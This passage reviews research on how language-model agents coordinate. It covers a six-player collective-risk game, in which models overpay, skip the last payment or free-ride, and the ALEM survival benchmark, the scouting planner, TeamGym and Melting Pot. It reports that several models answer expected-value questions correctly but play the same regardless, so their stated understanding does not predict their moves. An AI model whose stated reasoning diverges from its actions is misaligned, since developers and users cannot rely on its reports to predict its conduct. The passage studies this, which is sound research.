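When six copies of a language model reach the target of 120 in every game, they might be responding to the risk and to one another, or they might be contributing 2 units a round regardless. The success rate alone cannot distinguish these strategies. Huynh and colleagues therefore ran 3,950 games in which they varied the risk, the prompt and the partners separately, to find out which of these affects a model's contributions.

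They tested one model from each of five developers: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google), GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) and Grok 4.20 (xAI). They chose models that a company might run in large numbers, so most are small or fast production versions rather than their developers' strongest models. The Qwen model has no thinking mode, and the Grok model is the non-reasoning variant.

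### What each design isolates

Each prompt includes the record of past payments but not the pool's running total, so a model has to add up the payments to get the total.

Several features of the standard prompt could encourage a model to pay. The prompt calls the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster", and it states that the group "must" reach the target. It also hints at the equal split twice, once as an average of 2 per player per round and once in an example of a player who finishes with 20 units. It doesn't specify what the agent should try to achieve. The changed prompts remove or add these features.

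| Design | What the experimenters vary | What it isolates | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Risk, in eleven steps from 0 to 100% | Response to the stakes | 550 |
| Changed prompts | Hints, wording, stated goal, randomness of replies | Influence of the prompt | 750 |
| Questions during play | Separate questions about the game, with the standard prompt | Gap between answers and moves | 150 |
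| Scripted partners | The fixed rule that the other five seats follow, and the risk | Response to partners, compared with a computed best response | 1,000 |
| Two-model groups | Which two models play, with one to five seats for the first, and the risk | Effect of putting different habits together | 1,500 |

Each condition has ten games. A condition could be one model in self-play at 30% risk, or one split of seats between two models at 90% risk.

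### Payments that cannot help the payer

Paying the fair share at 10% risk is weak evidence that a model ignores the stakes, because a very cautious player would do the same. At zero risk, neither caution nor concern for the other five players can explain a payment, because it costs the payer money and benefits nobody.

Payments are also wasted once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it, whatever an agent believes its partners will do next. For example, if an agent pays 2 a round and its five partners pay nothing, the pool holds 12 units after round 6. Even if all six players paid the maximum of 4 in each of the four remaining rounds, they would add only 96, for a total of 108. If the partners always pay 4 instead, the pool grows by 22 a round and passes 120 in round 6.

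These tests do not rule out all other explanations. An agent might treat the target as an instruction and pay to comply with it. The changed prompts help check for this. An agent might also keep paying after settlement because it has miscounted the pool. The zero-risk test avoids this problem because the size of the pool makes no difference there.

### Self-play across eleven levels of risk

Every column of results except the first is an average over all eleven risk levels. "Payoff lost" compares each model's average payoff with the best a group could get, which is 40(1 − p) per player when the risk p is below one half and 20 when it is above. This best payoff averages 25.5 units over the eleven levels.

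| Model | Units paid at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% |

Four of the five models pay about as much at zero risk as they do at other levels. Luna responds only to whether there is any risk. It pays nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every level from 10% to 100%. For every model except Grok, average payments at positive risks below 50% are within 0.2 units of those at 50% and above. The human groups of 2008, by contrast, succeeded more often as the risk rose.

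The success rates are a poor guide to how well the models play. Gemini and Grok both reach the target in every game, but Gemini's players keep four times as much money. Nearly all of Gemini's players pay exactly 2 units in every round, which is ideal at high risk and wasteful at low risk. Grok's groups reach the 120-unit target in round 7 on average, and each player then pays another 13 units unnecessarily. Luna's 70% success rate treats ten zero-risk games as failures, although its groups sensibly paid nothing in them. It reached the target in 77 of the other 100 games.

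Qwen's players nearly always pay 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them pay nothing in the tenth. Only 2 of its 110 groups reached the target, although all 110 would have done so if every player had repeated its previous move. At 90% risk, its players pay an average of 18.4 units, still face the lottery, and end with about 2.2 units on average. If none had paid anything, they would have averaged 4. Grok's players end with even less at that risk despite meeting the target, because they pay 38.2 of their 40 units.

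Luna's failures begin with a reasonable choice. Suppose the pool holds 110 units before the last round. Five contributions of 2 would be enough to reach the target, so one player can safely skip. But all six players choose at once, and if two of them skip while the others contribute 2, the pool ends at 118 and the group misses the target.

Across all its games with the standard prompt, Luna skipped only 2% of last-round contributions when the group needed 2 units from every player, but 53% when fair shares from the other five would have been enough. If six players each skip independently with a probability of 53%, the chance that at most one skips is about 8%. In self-play, Luna's groups reached the target in 92% of the 99 games in which the pool was exactly on schedule before the last round, with 108 units, but in only 27% of the 26 games in which it was ahead of schedule.

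Copies of one model have no obvious way to decide which of them should skip. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes a similar problem in two-player games, where copies tend to choose the same action. This helps them in a stag hunt but hurts them when the best result requires them to choose different actions.

### Changing the prompt

Removing the two hints about an equal split did not make any model pay less. Gemini still paid exactly 2 a round in 97% of its seats, presumably because dividing the target among six players and ten rounds is easy. Without the hints, Qwen paid almost twice as much and reached the target in all 30 games. This would look like a large improvement by success rate alone, but Qwen's average payoff roughly halved, from 10.8 to 5.2 units.

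Replacing "climate account", "must" and "disaster" with neutral terms also left most of the zero-risk payments in place. Adding an opening paragraph about a paid experiment, which told the agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", did change them. The table shows the average number of units each seat paid.

| Model | Zero risk, standard prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
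|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

This suggests that Claude Haiku and Gemini more likely paid at zero risk because the prompt gave the group a target and the agent no goal than because they couldn't see that the money was wasted. Paying at zero risk is a mistake only for an agent that wants to keep its money, and the standard prompt does not give the agent that goal. This explanation fits Grok less well, because it still gave away more than 36 of its 40 units when told that only its own cash mattered.

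Stating the goal did not make most models adjust their payments to the size of the risk. Claude Haiku and Gemini now treated zero risk differently from 10%, but they paid the full fair share at 10%, as only a strongly risk-averse player would. Only Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. At 10%, its groups never reached the target, but their members averaged about 29 units, up from about 20 before the goal was stated, because they paid little and disaster was unlikely. They would have averaged 36 units if they had paid nothing.

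Huynh and colleagues tested only one version of the goal sentence, and only in self-play. They did not try a prompt that told agents to maximise the *group's* payoff, so the effect could come from having any explicit goal or specifically from being told to be selfish.

The two rewordings of the prompt kept every rule and both hints, but they changed some models' behavior enough to suggest that these results are not fixed traits. Under one rewording, Grok's average payment across 10% and 90% risk fell from 35.1 to 20.6 units, so its heavy overpayment depends on details of phrasing that most people would consider irrelevant. The share of Qwen's seats that skipped the last payment ranged from 41% to 100% across the prompts. The other three models' average payments were much more stable.

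### Correct answers, unchanged play

A model might contribute the same amount at every risk level because it cannot work out which option is worth more. To check this, Huynh and colleagues repeated the standard games at three risk levels and asked the model in the first seat extra questions after its moves in rounds 1, 5 and 10. The answers never became part of the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, though the answers to these were just numbers printed in the prompt.

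A harder question was which plan gives the higher average payoff: paying 2 every round in a group that reaches the target, or paying nothing in a group that misses it. Paying nothing is better at 10% risk, paying 2 is better at 90%, and the two plans are equal at 50%.

| Model | Correct answers, all risks | Says paying nothing is better, 10% risk | Says paying nothing is better, 90% risk | Units paid, 10% risk | Units paid, 90% risk |
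|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 100% | 3% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 93% | 7% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 77% | 67% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

When asked whether paying nothing is better, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna almost completely reverse their answers between low and high risk, but their payments barely change. Qwen always answers that paying nothing is better, but pays in nine of the ten rounds.

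At least some of this gap has innocent explanations. A very risk-averse player could correctly say that keeping the money has the higher average payoff and still prefer a guaranteed 20 units. The question also specifies whether the group succeeds, which an agent choosing a move has to guess, and it sets out the comparison explicitly, which the request for a move does not. The response format may matter too, because the request for a move asks for only the decision, while the question rules out only text after the answer, so an agent can write out its working first. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at zero risk, where a correct answer followed by a payment would have been much harder to explain in these ways.

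A developer who tested these three models with questions about expected value would have concluded that they understood the stakes, but would have been wrong to predict their play from that conclusion.

### Partners that follow a script

In self-play, each player's behaviour affects the others', so it is hard to say what any one player should have done. Scripted partners solve this problem. One model plays with five partners that all follow the same rule, and a computer tries all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves to find the one that earns the model the most.

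- If the partners always pay 0, the target is out of reach and the best response is to pay nothing.
- If the partners always pay 4, they reach the target without help and the best response is again to pay nothing.
- If the partners always pay 2, the best response is to pay nothing when the risk is below one half and exactly 20 units when it is above.

A fourth script copies the group by paying whichever allowed amount is closest to the average the other five players paid in the previous round. Each copier averages the model's last payment with those of the four other copiers, who all start at 2. The result is 1.6, 2 or 2.4, depending on whether the model paid 0, 2 or 4, and the closest allowed amount is always 2. The copiers therefore pay 2 whatever the model does, so this script doesn't really test how models treat partners that respond to them.

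Models contributed something in all 1,000 scripted games, including the 500 in which contributing nothing was best at every risk level. They played optimally in 186 games, and in all of these the best response happened to be the fair share of 20.

The prompt does not include the fact that the partners are scripted, so an agent may reasonably pay in the first few rounds while it learns how they behave. The next table therefore gives the total units paid and the units paid after the outcome was settled, averaged over 50 games per entry.

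| Model | Total, partners pay 0 | Total, partners pay 4 | Paid after settlement, partners pay 0 | Paid after settlement, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models stop contributing almost entirely once their contributions can no longer change the outcome, while Qwen and Grok continue. That the three stop shows that a model can work out the state of the pool from the record. With generous partners, Luna comes closest to the best response, contributing only 4.5 units in total. Qwen contributes more with partners who give nothing (29.9 units) than with partners who give their fair share (18.1), as if it were trying to make up a shortfall too large for one player.

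The study's title, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, is a little too strong, because every model except Grok adapts to its partners, if imperfectly. For these models, the type of partner explains between 69% and 92% of the variation in how much each model pays across the three scripts with fixed amounts. They hardly respond to risk, which explains at most 5% of the variation, even counting its interaction with the type of partner. For an agent that always played the best response, that figure would be 50%.

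Grok's total payments depended far more on its random choice in round 1 than on its partners or the risk. It opened with 4 units in 103 of its 200 scripted games and with 2 in the rest, before it had any information about its partners, and then largely repeated that choice. Its total averaged 38.0 in games that it opened with 4 and 23.3 in games that it opened with 2.

Rules as simple as the hand-written ones described earlier reproduce much of this behaviour. "Pay 2, then nothing in round 10" predicts 94% of Qwen's moves across all the games with the standard prompt. "Pay 2 until the outcome is settled, then stop" predicts 99% of Gemini's, but this is only 3 percentage points more than "always pay 2" predicts.

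### How one missed payment sinks a group

Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 of their games at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games at the same risks (95% interval 20% to 53%).

In a typical failure, each of the six players contributes 2 units per round for the first nine rounds, so the pool holds 108 units and the group is exactly on schedule to reach the target of 120. In round 10, the five Gemini players contribute 2 units each and the Qwen player contributes nothing, which leaves the pool at 118, 2 units short.

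At 90% risk, each Gemini player has 20 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of 2 units. The Qwen player has 22 left, for an expected payoff of 2.2. It would have kept 20 for certain if it had made the last payment of 2 units. Withholding that payment lowered its own expected payoff by 17.8 units and each partner's by 18.

Any one of the Gemini players could have saved the group by paying 4 instead of 2 once, but they had no reason to, based on the earlier moves. The Qwen player had paid its exact share nine times in a row, and everyone makes the last move simultaneously, so the others couldn't see the problem until it was too late to respond. An agent can protect itself against this only by building up a margin in advance, however well it reacts to its partners' moves.

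Qwen's skipped last payments were a common cause of failure. Across all two-model groups, Qwen skipped 92% of its last payments when the pool stood at exactly 108, while Gemini skipped 0.1%. Of the 385 two-model games that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. If every Qwen seat that paid nothing in the last round had paid 2 instead, 298 of those 323 groups would have succeeded. This calculation holds all other moves fixed, which is reasonable because nobody can react to a change in the final round. It doesn't show that an instruction to keep paying would work, since the instruction might also change Qwen's earlier moves.

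### What a margin buys, and what it costs

Groups of five Claude Haiku seats and one Qwen seat reached the target in all 30 games, and so did groups of five Grok seats and one Qwen seat. Haiku and Grok both pay more than their fair share, so the group can lose a payment and still reach the target. The table shows the average earnings of the five seats at each risk level.

| Five seats, with one Qwen seat | Games reaching the target | Payoff per seat, 10% risk | Payoff per seat, 50% risk | Payoff per seat, 90% risk |
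|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 18.7 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11 of 30 | 18.7 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 of 30 | 18.6 | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 of 30 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Claude Haiku players contribute about 21.3 units each, 1.3 more than the fair share, which acts as inexpensive insurance against missing the target. In a group of identical Gemini agents, the extra money would be wasted. When the group includes a Qwen agent and the risk is 90%, it leaves each Claude Haiku player with twice as much as a Gemini player on average. At 10% risk it makes no difference, because missing the target hardly matters.

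At 90% risk, Grok's players meet the target every time, but they overshoot it by so much that they average only 3.5 units, less than the 4 they would average if nobody in the group contributed anything. They also average less than the Gemini players, whose groups usually miss the target.

A Grok agent is still valuable to partners who contribute too little. One Grok agent was enough for a group with five Qwen agents to reach the target in 25 of 30 games. At 90% risk, the Qwen agents in these groups finished with an average of 13.5 units, compared with about 2 in all-Qwen groups. The Grok agent finished with an average of 8.8.

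A generous member doesn't help every group. Groups of one Claude Haiku agent and five Luna agents reached the target in only 53% of 30 games, compared with 78% of 60 games for groups of six Luna agents. This is probably because Luna agents tend to skip the last payment when the pool is ahead of schedule. Claude Haiku's extra payments put the pool ahead, several Luna agents then rely on one another to pay the rest, and the pool loses its lead.

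Most models also contribute less when they play with several generous partners. In groups with five Grok agents, Claude Haiku contributes 16.1 units, Gemini 14.6 and Luna 10.5. Huynh and colleagues describe this as free-riding, but the term fits Luna better than the other two, because most of Luna's shortfall comes before the pool reaches 120. Around nine-tenths of the shortfall for Claude Haiku and Gemini comes after that point, when ceasing to contribute harms nobody.

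### Limits, and tests of stronger models

With only ten games per condition, a group that succeeds in all ten could still have a true success rate as low as about 69%. Combining the three risk levels, as in the 11 of 30 result, reduces this uncertainty and is reasonable because the models play so similarly at all three.

Another weakness is that each model's agents sat next to each other, in the same positions in all ten games of a condition, so an apparent effect of group composition could partly be an effect of seating position. A single Qwen agent, for example, was always at one end of the player list. The agents also saw no running total, so it is unclear how much of the payment after settlement comes from poor arithmetic. Repeating the experiment with the total displayed would answer this.

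Prompt wording probably matters more than either of these. All the scripted and two-model games used the standard prompt, and how often Qwen skipped the last payment varied widely with the wording. With a different prompt, the same group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent might succeed much more often or almost never. The weakness of an exact split would remain because it follows from the rules of the game, but the 11 of 30 figure is specific to this prompt and these model versions.

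The study covers one game, in English, so it can't show whether larger models would do better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from nine other coordination problems, in which agents had unfamiliar partners and no prior agreement. The models include Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are from larger or more capable lines by three of the same developers. More capable models, or more reasoning effort, did not reliably produce better coordination. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that any convention would be arbitrary, then chose one anyway and called it "natural". Its partner, GPT-5.2, had no way to tell which. Paying in the last round needs no such convention, so stronger models might well avoid Qwen's mistake but still have trouble deciding who should skip, as Luna did.

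*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies the collective-risk game and two other social dilemmas. It finds that the preferences a language model shows in standard economic tests do not consistently predict its choices in these games. But a statistical model fitted to an agent's choices in one of the three dilemmas does help predict its choices in the others, which suggests that at least some of the agent's habits carry over from one set of rules to another.

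The statistical model also estimates how far an agent looks ahead and how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, separately from what it values. Grok's wasted payments show why this separation is useful. An agent that pays 4 units because it paid 4 last time may look extremely generous, but its payments are weak evidence of how much it cares for the group.

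## Mixed teams in longer tasks

In the collective-risk game, every player sees every payment, all six move at once, and the only choice is how much to pay. A team that has to build a shelter or clear hazards from a hillside must also find out what needs doing, decide who does it, and get the right members to the right place in time. Such a team can also fail because an agent doesn't know about a problem its teammate can see, two agents set off for the same job, or a partner arrives a few steps late.

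Longer tasks also give agents more chance to recover from mistakes. When Qwen skipped its payment in round 10, its group failed because nobody had a move left. In a game of several thousand steps, agents can often try again, though they lose time. However, nobody can compute the best response in a world this large, so researchers usually compare agents with reference points such as trained policies, hand-written programs and people.

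### A survival world for three agents

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this kind called ALEM. A warrior, a forager and a miner explore a world of nine levels, where they gather materials, make tools, trade supplies and fight monsters. A game lasts up to 10,000 steps but ends early if all three die. Each agent sees its teammates' positions, health and messages, but only the part of the map around it.

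The program generates a new map for every game. It also chooses at random which trees, rocks, monsters and building sites involve teamwork, so agents cannot memorise where they will need each other. These team tasks come in three forms:

- In a hard synchronous task, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. An agent that tries alone gets nothing.
- In a soft synchronous task, one agent can do the job alone, but agents that act together earn a bonus.
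- In a handover, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a few steps. If nobody finishes a building in time, the site resets and the first agent gets its materials back.

A single number between 0 and 1 sets the difficulty of coordinating. It leaves the map and the number of team tasks unchanged.

| | Easy (0.3) | Medium (0.6) | Hard (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at another role's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |
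| Chance that a solo attempt at a soft task fails | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Time allowed for a handover | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |

Harder settings also require all three agents, instead of two, more often.

The soft tasks are a version of the stag hunt, and the Hard setting gives agents more reason to seek partners but less time to act with them. In the earlier example, with a stag worth 5 and a hare worth 1, the threshold for joining the hunt was 0.2. If the hare escapes nine times in ten, as on Hard, a single solo attempt is worth only 0.1 and the threshold drops to 0.02. Agents that can keep retrying alone have less reason to seek partners. A low score on Hard is more likely to reflect poor execution than a sensible reluctance to rely on others.

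The game has 93 achievements, and each gives a reward only the first time any team member unlocks it. The coordination score is the reward a team earns from teamwork achievements, as a percentage of the maximum. The base score is the same percentage for all other achievements.

### Thirteen models, trained agents and three people

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies. The two commercial models played 10 games at each difficulty, and the others played 20. None of the models had trained on the game, but the prompt included the rules and listed nearby team tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning and wrote a program that controls all three characters using the whole map. Three of the researchers also played as a team, once on Easy and once on Hard.

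| Team | Base, Hard | Coordination, Hard | Total, Hard | Total, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
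| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| Program with full information | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 | 31.1 |
| Three researchers, one game each | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 |

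GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of an agent that plays well but coordinates poorly. It has the second-highest base score of the language models on Hard, but less than half the coordination score of Gemma 4 26B, a much cheaper model that gave a usable action in only 62% of its replies. GPT-5.4's teams traded supplies more than any others, so it wasn't ignoring its teammates, but trading does not bring two agents to the same rock in the same step.

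Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinates on Hard about as well as agents trained for a billion steps. But averaged over the three difficulties, it earned only 18% of the available reward for hard synchronous tasks, and no other language model earned more than 9%. Building together is even harder, because the team first has to gather the materials and work through a chain of tools. Gemini earned 7% of the available reward for building and the billion-step agents earned none, presumably because trial and error almost never produces such a long sequence of actions.

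The 13 models average a total score of about 6% at every difficulty, while the billion-step agents fall from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most language models coordinate too rarely for the tighter conditions to make a difference. If so, the models' steady scores are a sign of weak coordination rather than robustness to harder conditions.

On Hard, the researchers' lead over Gemini comes almost entirely from the base score. Their coordination score of 18.9% is well inside the 95% interval for Gemini's (13.5% to 21.5%), but they reached it in 455 steps, while Gemini's games on Hard averaged roughly 1,100. The researchers sat at one keyboard and talked freely. Their results show that higher scores are possible, but are weak evidence of how an ordinary human team would do, because the researchers had designed the game and played it only once at each difficulty.

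A separate experiment tested whether teamwork is what makes ALEM difficult. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the base reward when it played alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% once roles mattered, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. Each successive drop is within the margin of error, but the overall drop is large.

### What agents use messages for

Agents in ALEM can broadcast a short message at every step. They can also keep private notes, which matter because the prompt otherwise includes only the last eight observations and actions. On Hard, Tessera and colleagues removed first one of these features and then the other, and also reduced how much the models could reason before choosing an action.

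| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro: base | Gemma 4 31B: coordination | Gemma 4 31B: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score falls by 70%, but its base score falls by only a sixth. Reducing reasoning lowers both scores in both models, so its effect is less specific to teamwork than that of removing messages.

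The content of the messages helps explain this. Early in one game, a Gemini agent picked out a tree that needed three agents, gave each teammate a side to stand on, and proposed that they all wait until everyone was in place. When another language model classified 2,375 messages, it labeled about 36% of Gemini's as dealing with the timing of joint actions, compared with 22% of Gemma's. The classifier belongs to the Gemini family and nobody checked its labels systematically against human ones, so the exact percentages are less certain than the scores.

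Gemini's notes often list the next few moves in order, sometimes with a teammate's expected actions, while Gemma's mostly repeat positions and health that the next observation will include anyway. This may be why Gemma performs almost as well without notes.

Messages are of little use if agents don't know what to discuss. Given a full guide to survival and crafting but no explanation of joint actions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination. With the rules for joint actions and prompts about nearby team tasks, it scored 8.8%. The scores in the main comparison therefore measure how well agents carry out teamwork that the prompt has already pointed out. Noticing the need for teamwork is a separate skill, which Gemma at least seems to mostly lack.

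### Putting different models in one team

Tessera and colleagues then formed six mixed teams and ran them on Hard. They compared each team's scores with the average scores of its three models in uniform teams. Coordination was lower in all six teams, by 1.3 to 6.9 points and by 3.3 on average. The base score was higher in five of the six, with an average gain of 1.1 points across all six.

The scoring rule may partly explain the higher base score. An achievement counts for the whole team as soon as one member unlocks it, so a capable member can raise the score of two weaker ones without any cooperation.

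The reason coordination suffered is less clear. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their communication conventions, planning horizons or actions, much as agents from separate self-play runs do in Overcooked. But mixed teams could fall below the average even if their members understood one another perfectly. A joint action fails if any participant is late or in the wrong place, so a team's result may depend mostly on its weaker members.

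Weak members can't fully explain the low scores of the team that mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B. In uniform teams, these models score 17.5, 9.5 and 8.8, an average of 11.9. With Gemini as the miner, the mixed team scored 8.6, about the same as the uniform Gemma teams, so the Gemma models seem to have limited it. With Gemini as the warrior, it scored only 5.0, which is worse than either uniform Gemma team.

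The gap between 5.0 and 8.6 is larger than the average loss from mixing models. An experimenter who tried only one role assignment could have reported either a mild or a severe loss for the same three models. The result doesn't show that Gemini is better suited to mining, because all three agents changed roles at once.

The results from these six teams are initial evidence, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the teams are this same trio in different roles, and counting each combination of models once reduces the average loss from 3.3 to 2.9 points. Five of the teams played only ten games each. The comparisons also share baselines. Gemini plays in four of the teams, so if luck raised its uniform teams' score to 17.5, all four losses are exaggerated. All the results come from one game at one difficulty setting, with no Claude models.

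### Scouting a task before committing to it

ALEM's prompt includes the number of agents a nearby task needs. In many real jobs, a team has to find out what a task needs first. In *Coordination of Heterogeneous Teams with Uncertain Task Requirements*, Lee and Ornik (2026) simulate a team that knows where its tasks are but not which skill each one requires. Their motivating example is a set of threats in mountainous terrain, where sending the wrong specialist could mean losing that team member. If a task is equally likely to need any of three skills, an agent with only one of them is the wrong choice two times in three.

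Some agents are scouts. When a scout reaches a viewpoint, it immediately learns the requirements of every task visible from there, and the whole team shares the information. Some scouts can also carry out tasks, so they have to choose between looking and working. An agent may not attempt a task until its requirement is known and the agent has the right skill. No agents are therefore lost in the simulation, and uncertainty only makes the team take longer to finish.

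A neural network directs all the agents, choosing among four kinds of action: carrying out a known task, observing unknown tasks, waiting, or "staging", which means moving close to an unknown task to be ready when a scout discovers what it requires. Lee and Ornik trained the network on 12,800 simulated missions on one outdoor map. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that scouts everything before starting work and one that scouts and works at the same time but plans the two separately. The table gives average completion times as multiples of the best possible time for a planner given every requirement from the start.

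| Map | Learned planner | Learned planner without staging | Scout first, then work | Scout and work, planned separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, used in training | 1.43 | 1.74 | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| Outdoor, new | 1.37 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Indoor, new and larger | 1.90 | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.20 |

The learned planner is 12% to 20% faster than the better of the two simpler methods on each map, including an indoor map with more agents, tasks and skills than it was trained on (though with only nine test problems). Lee and Ornik credit this to planning discovery and execution jointly, but their results suggest that most of the measured benefit comes from staging, which means having specialists wait near a task they may be needed for. Without staging, the learned planner is about as slow as the method that plans scouting and work separately, and neither simpler method could stage specialists.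 It would be interesting to test the simpler methods with the same option.

Here, one program controls every agent and information travels instantly, so agents don't have to persuade each other or predict whether others will turn up, and the only uncertainty is about the tasks.

### When each member holds part of the answer

Information can also be inside the team already but split among its members. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measure what this costs, using 341 problems based on legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem, they look for a minimal set of facts that together support the right decision, where removing any one fact leaves the decision unsupported. They then compare three conditions:

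1. One model receives all the facts and decides.
2. Each member of a team receives one of the facts. A coordinator questions one member at a time and then decides.
3. The team works in the same way, but members have to find their facts in portions of the original documents.

Across eight language models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower in the second condition than in the first, and a further 19.9 points lower in the third. One model filled every role in a given team and the team shared one payoff, so neither unfamiliar conventions between models nor conflicting goals can explain the drop. The size of the first gap depends on how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once when given all the facts, which removes problems that both a single model and a team would fail to solve.

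Part of the coordinator's disadvantage comes from asking the wrong questions. In the finance problems, Park and colleagues compared the coordinator with a simple rule under which members speak in a fixed order. The fixed order did better by 17.8 points when each member held one fact, and by 31.4 points when one member held all but one of the facts. In the second case, almost every member with a fact spoke, but the coordinator asked narrow questions and the well-informed member often answered only what it was asked. Adding a list of the topics that member knew about, with an instruction to report on each, removed much of the increase in the gap.

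Members who hold no relevant facts can hurt a team more by contributing than by staying silent. In 44 tax problems, some members held no relevant fact and everyone answered at once. When these uninformed members also received source documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Park and colleagues then deleted the uninformed members' messages, left the others unchanged and asked for a new decision. Success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. The correct facts had already been in the discussion, but the decision-maker failed to use them when the uninformed members' messages were also present. The experiment doesn't show whether those messages misled the decision-maker or just made the discussion too long.

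Here some members contributed too much, which is the opposite danger to Qwen's missing payment. A designer who encouraged everyone to take part would make the excess worse.

The best way to organise a discussion also depends on who knows what. In the legal problems, letting each speaker choose the next one did 3.9 points better than simultaneous answers when the whole team shared one fact from the start, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra member with no fact. Very tight limits on message length also lowered success rates. On two sets of legal problems, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with a limit of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) per message and 78.6% with a limit of 128, but raising the limit to 256 brought no further improvement.

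Training can change how a team communicates. Park and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only for the quality of the final decision, and let each speaker choose the next. On new finance problems with larger teams than most of those in training, the share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, and the average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%. In another experiment, a coordinator trained on contracts learned to question every member and kept doing so on merger agreements, but its score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. More conversation is therefore not proof of better coordination. Each experiment was a single training run.

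### Partners absent from development

None of these experiments tests whether an agent that has learned to work with one group can work with another. Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations for trained agents, was built to test this. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) divides each test into a substrate, which is the physical world and its rules, and a background population of other agents. Developers can train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test. During the test, the developers' agents usually play with both familiar partners and members of the background population.

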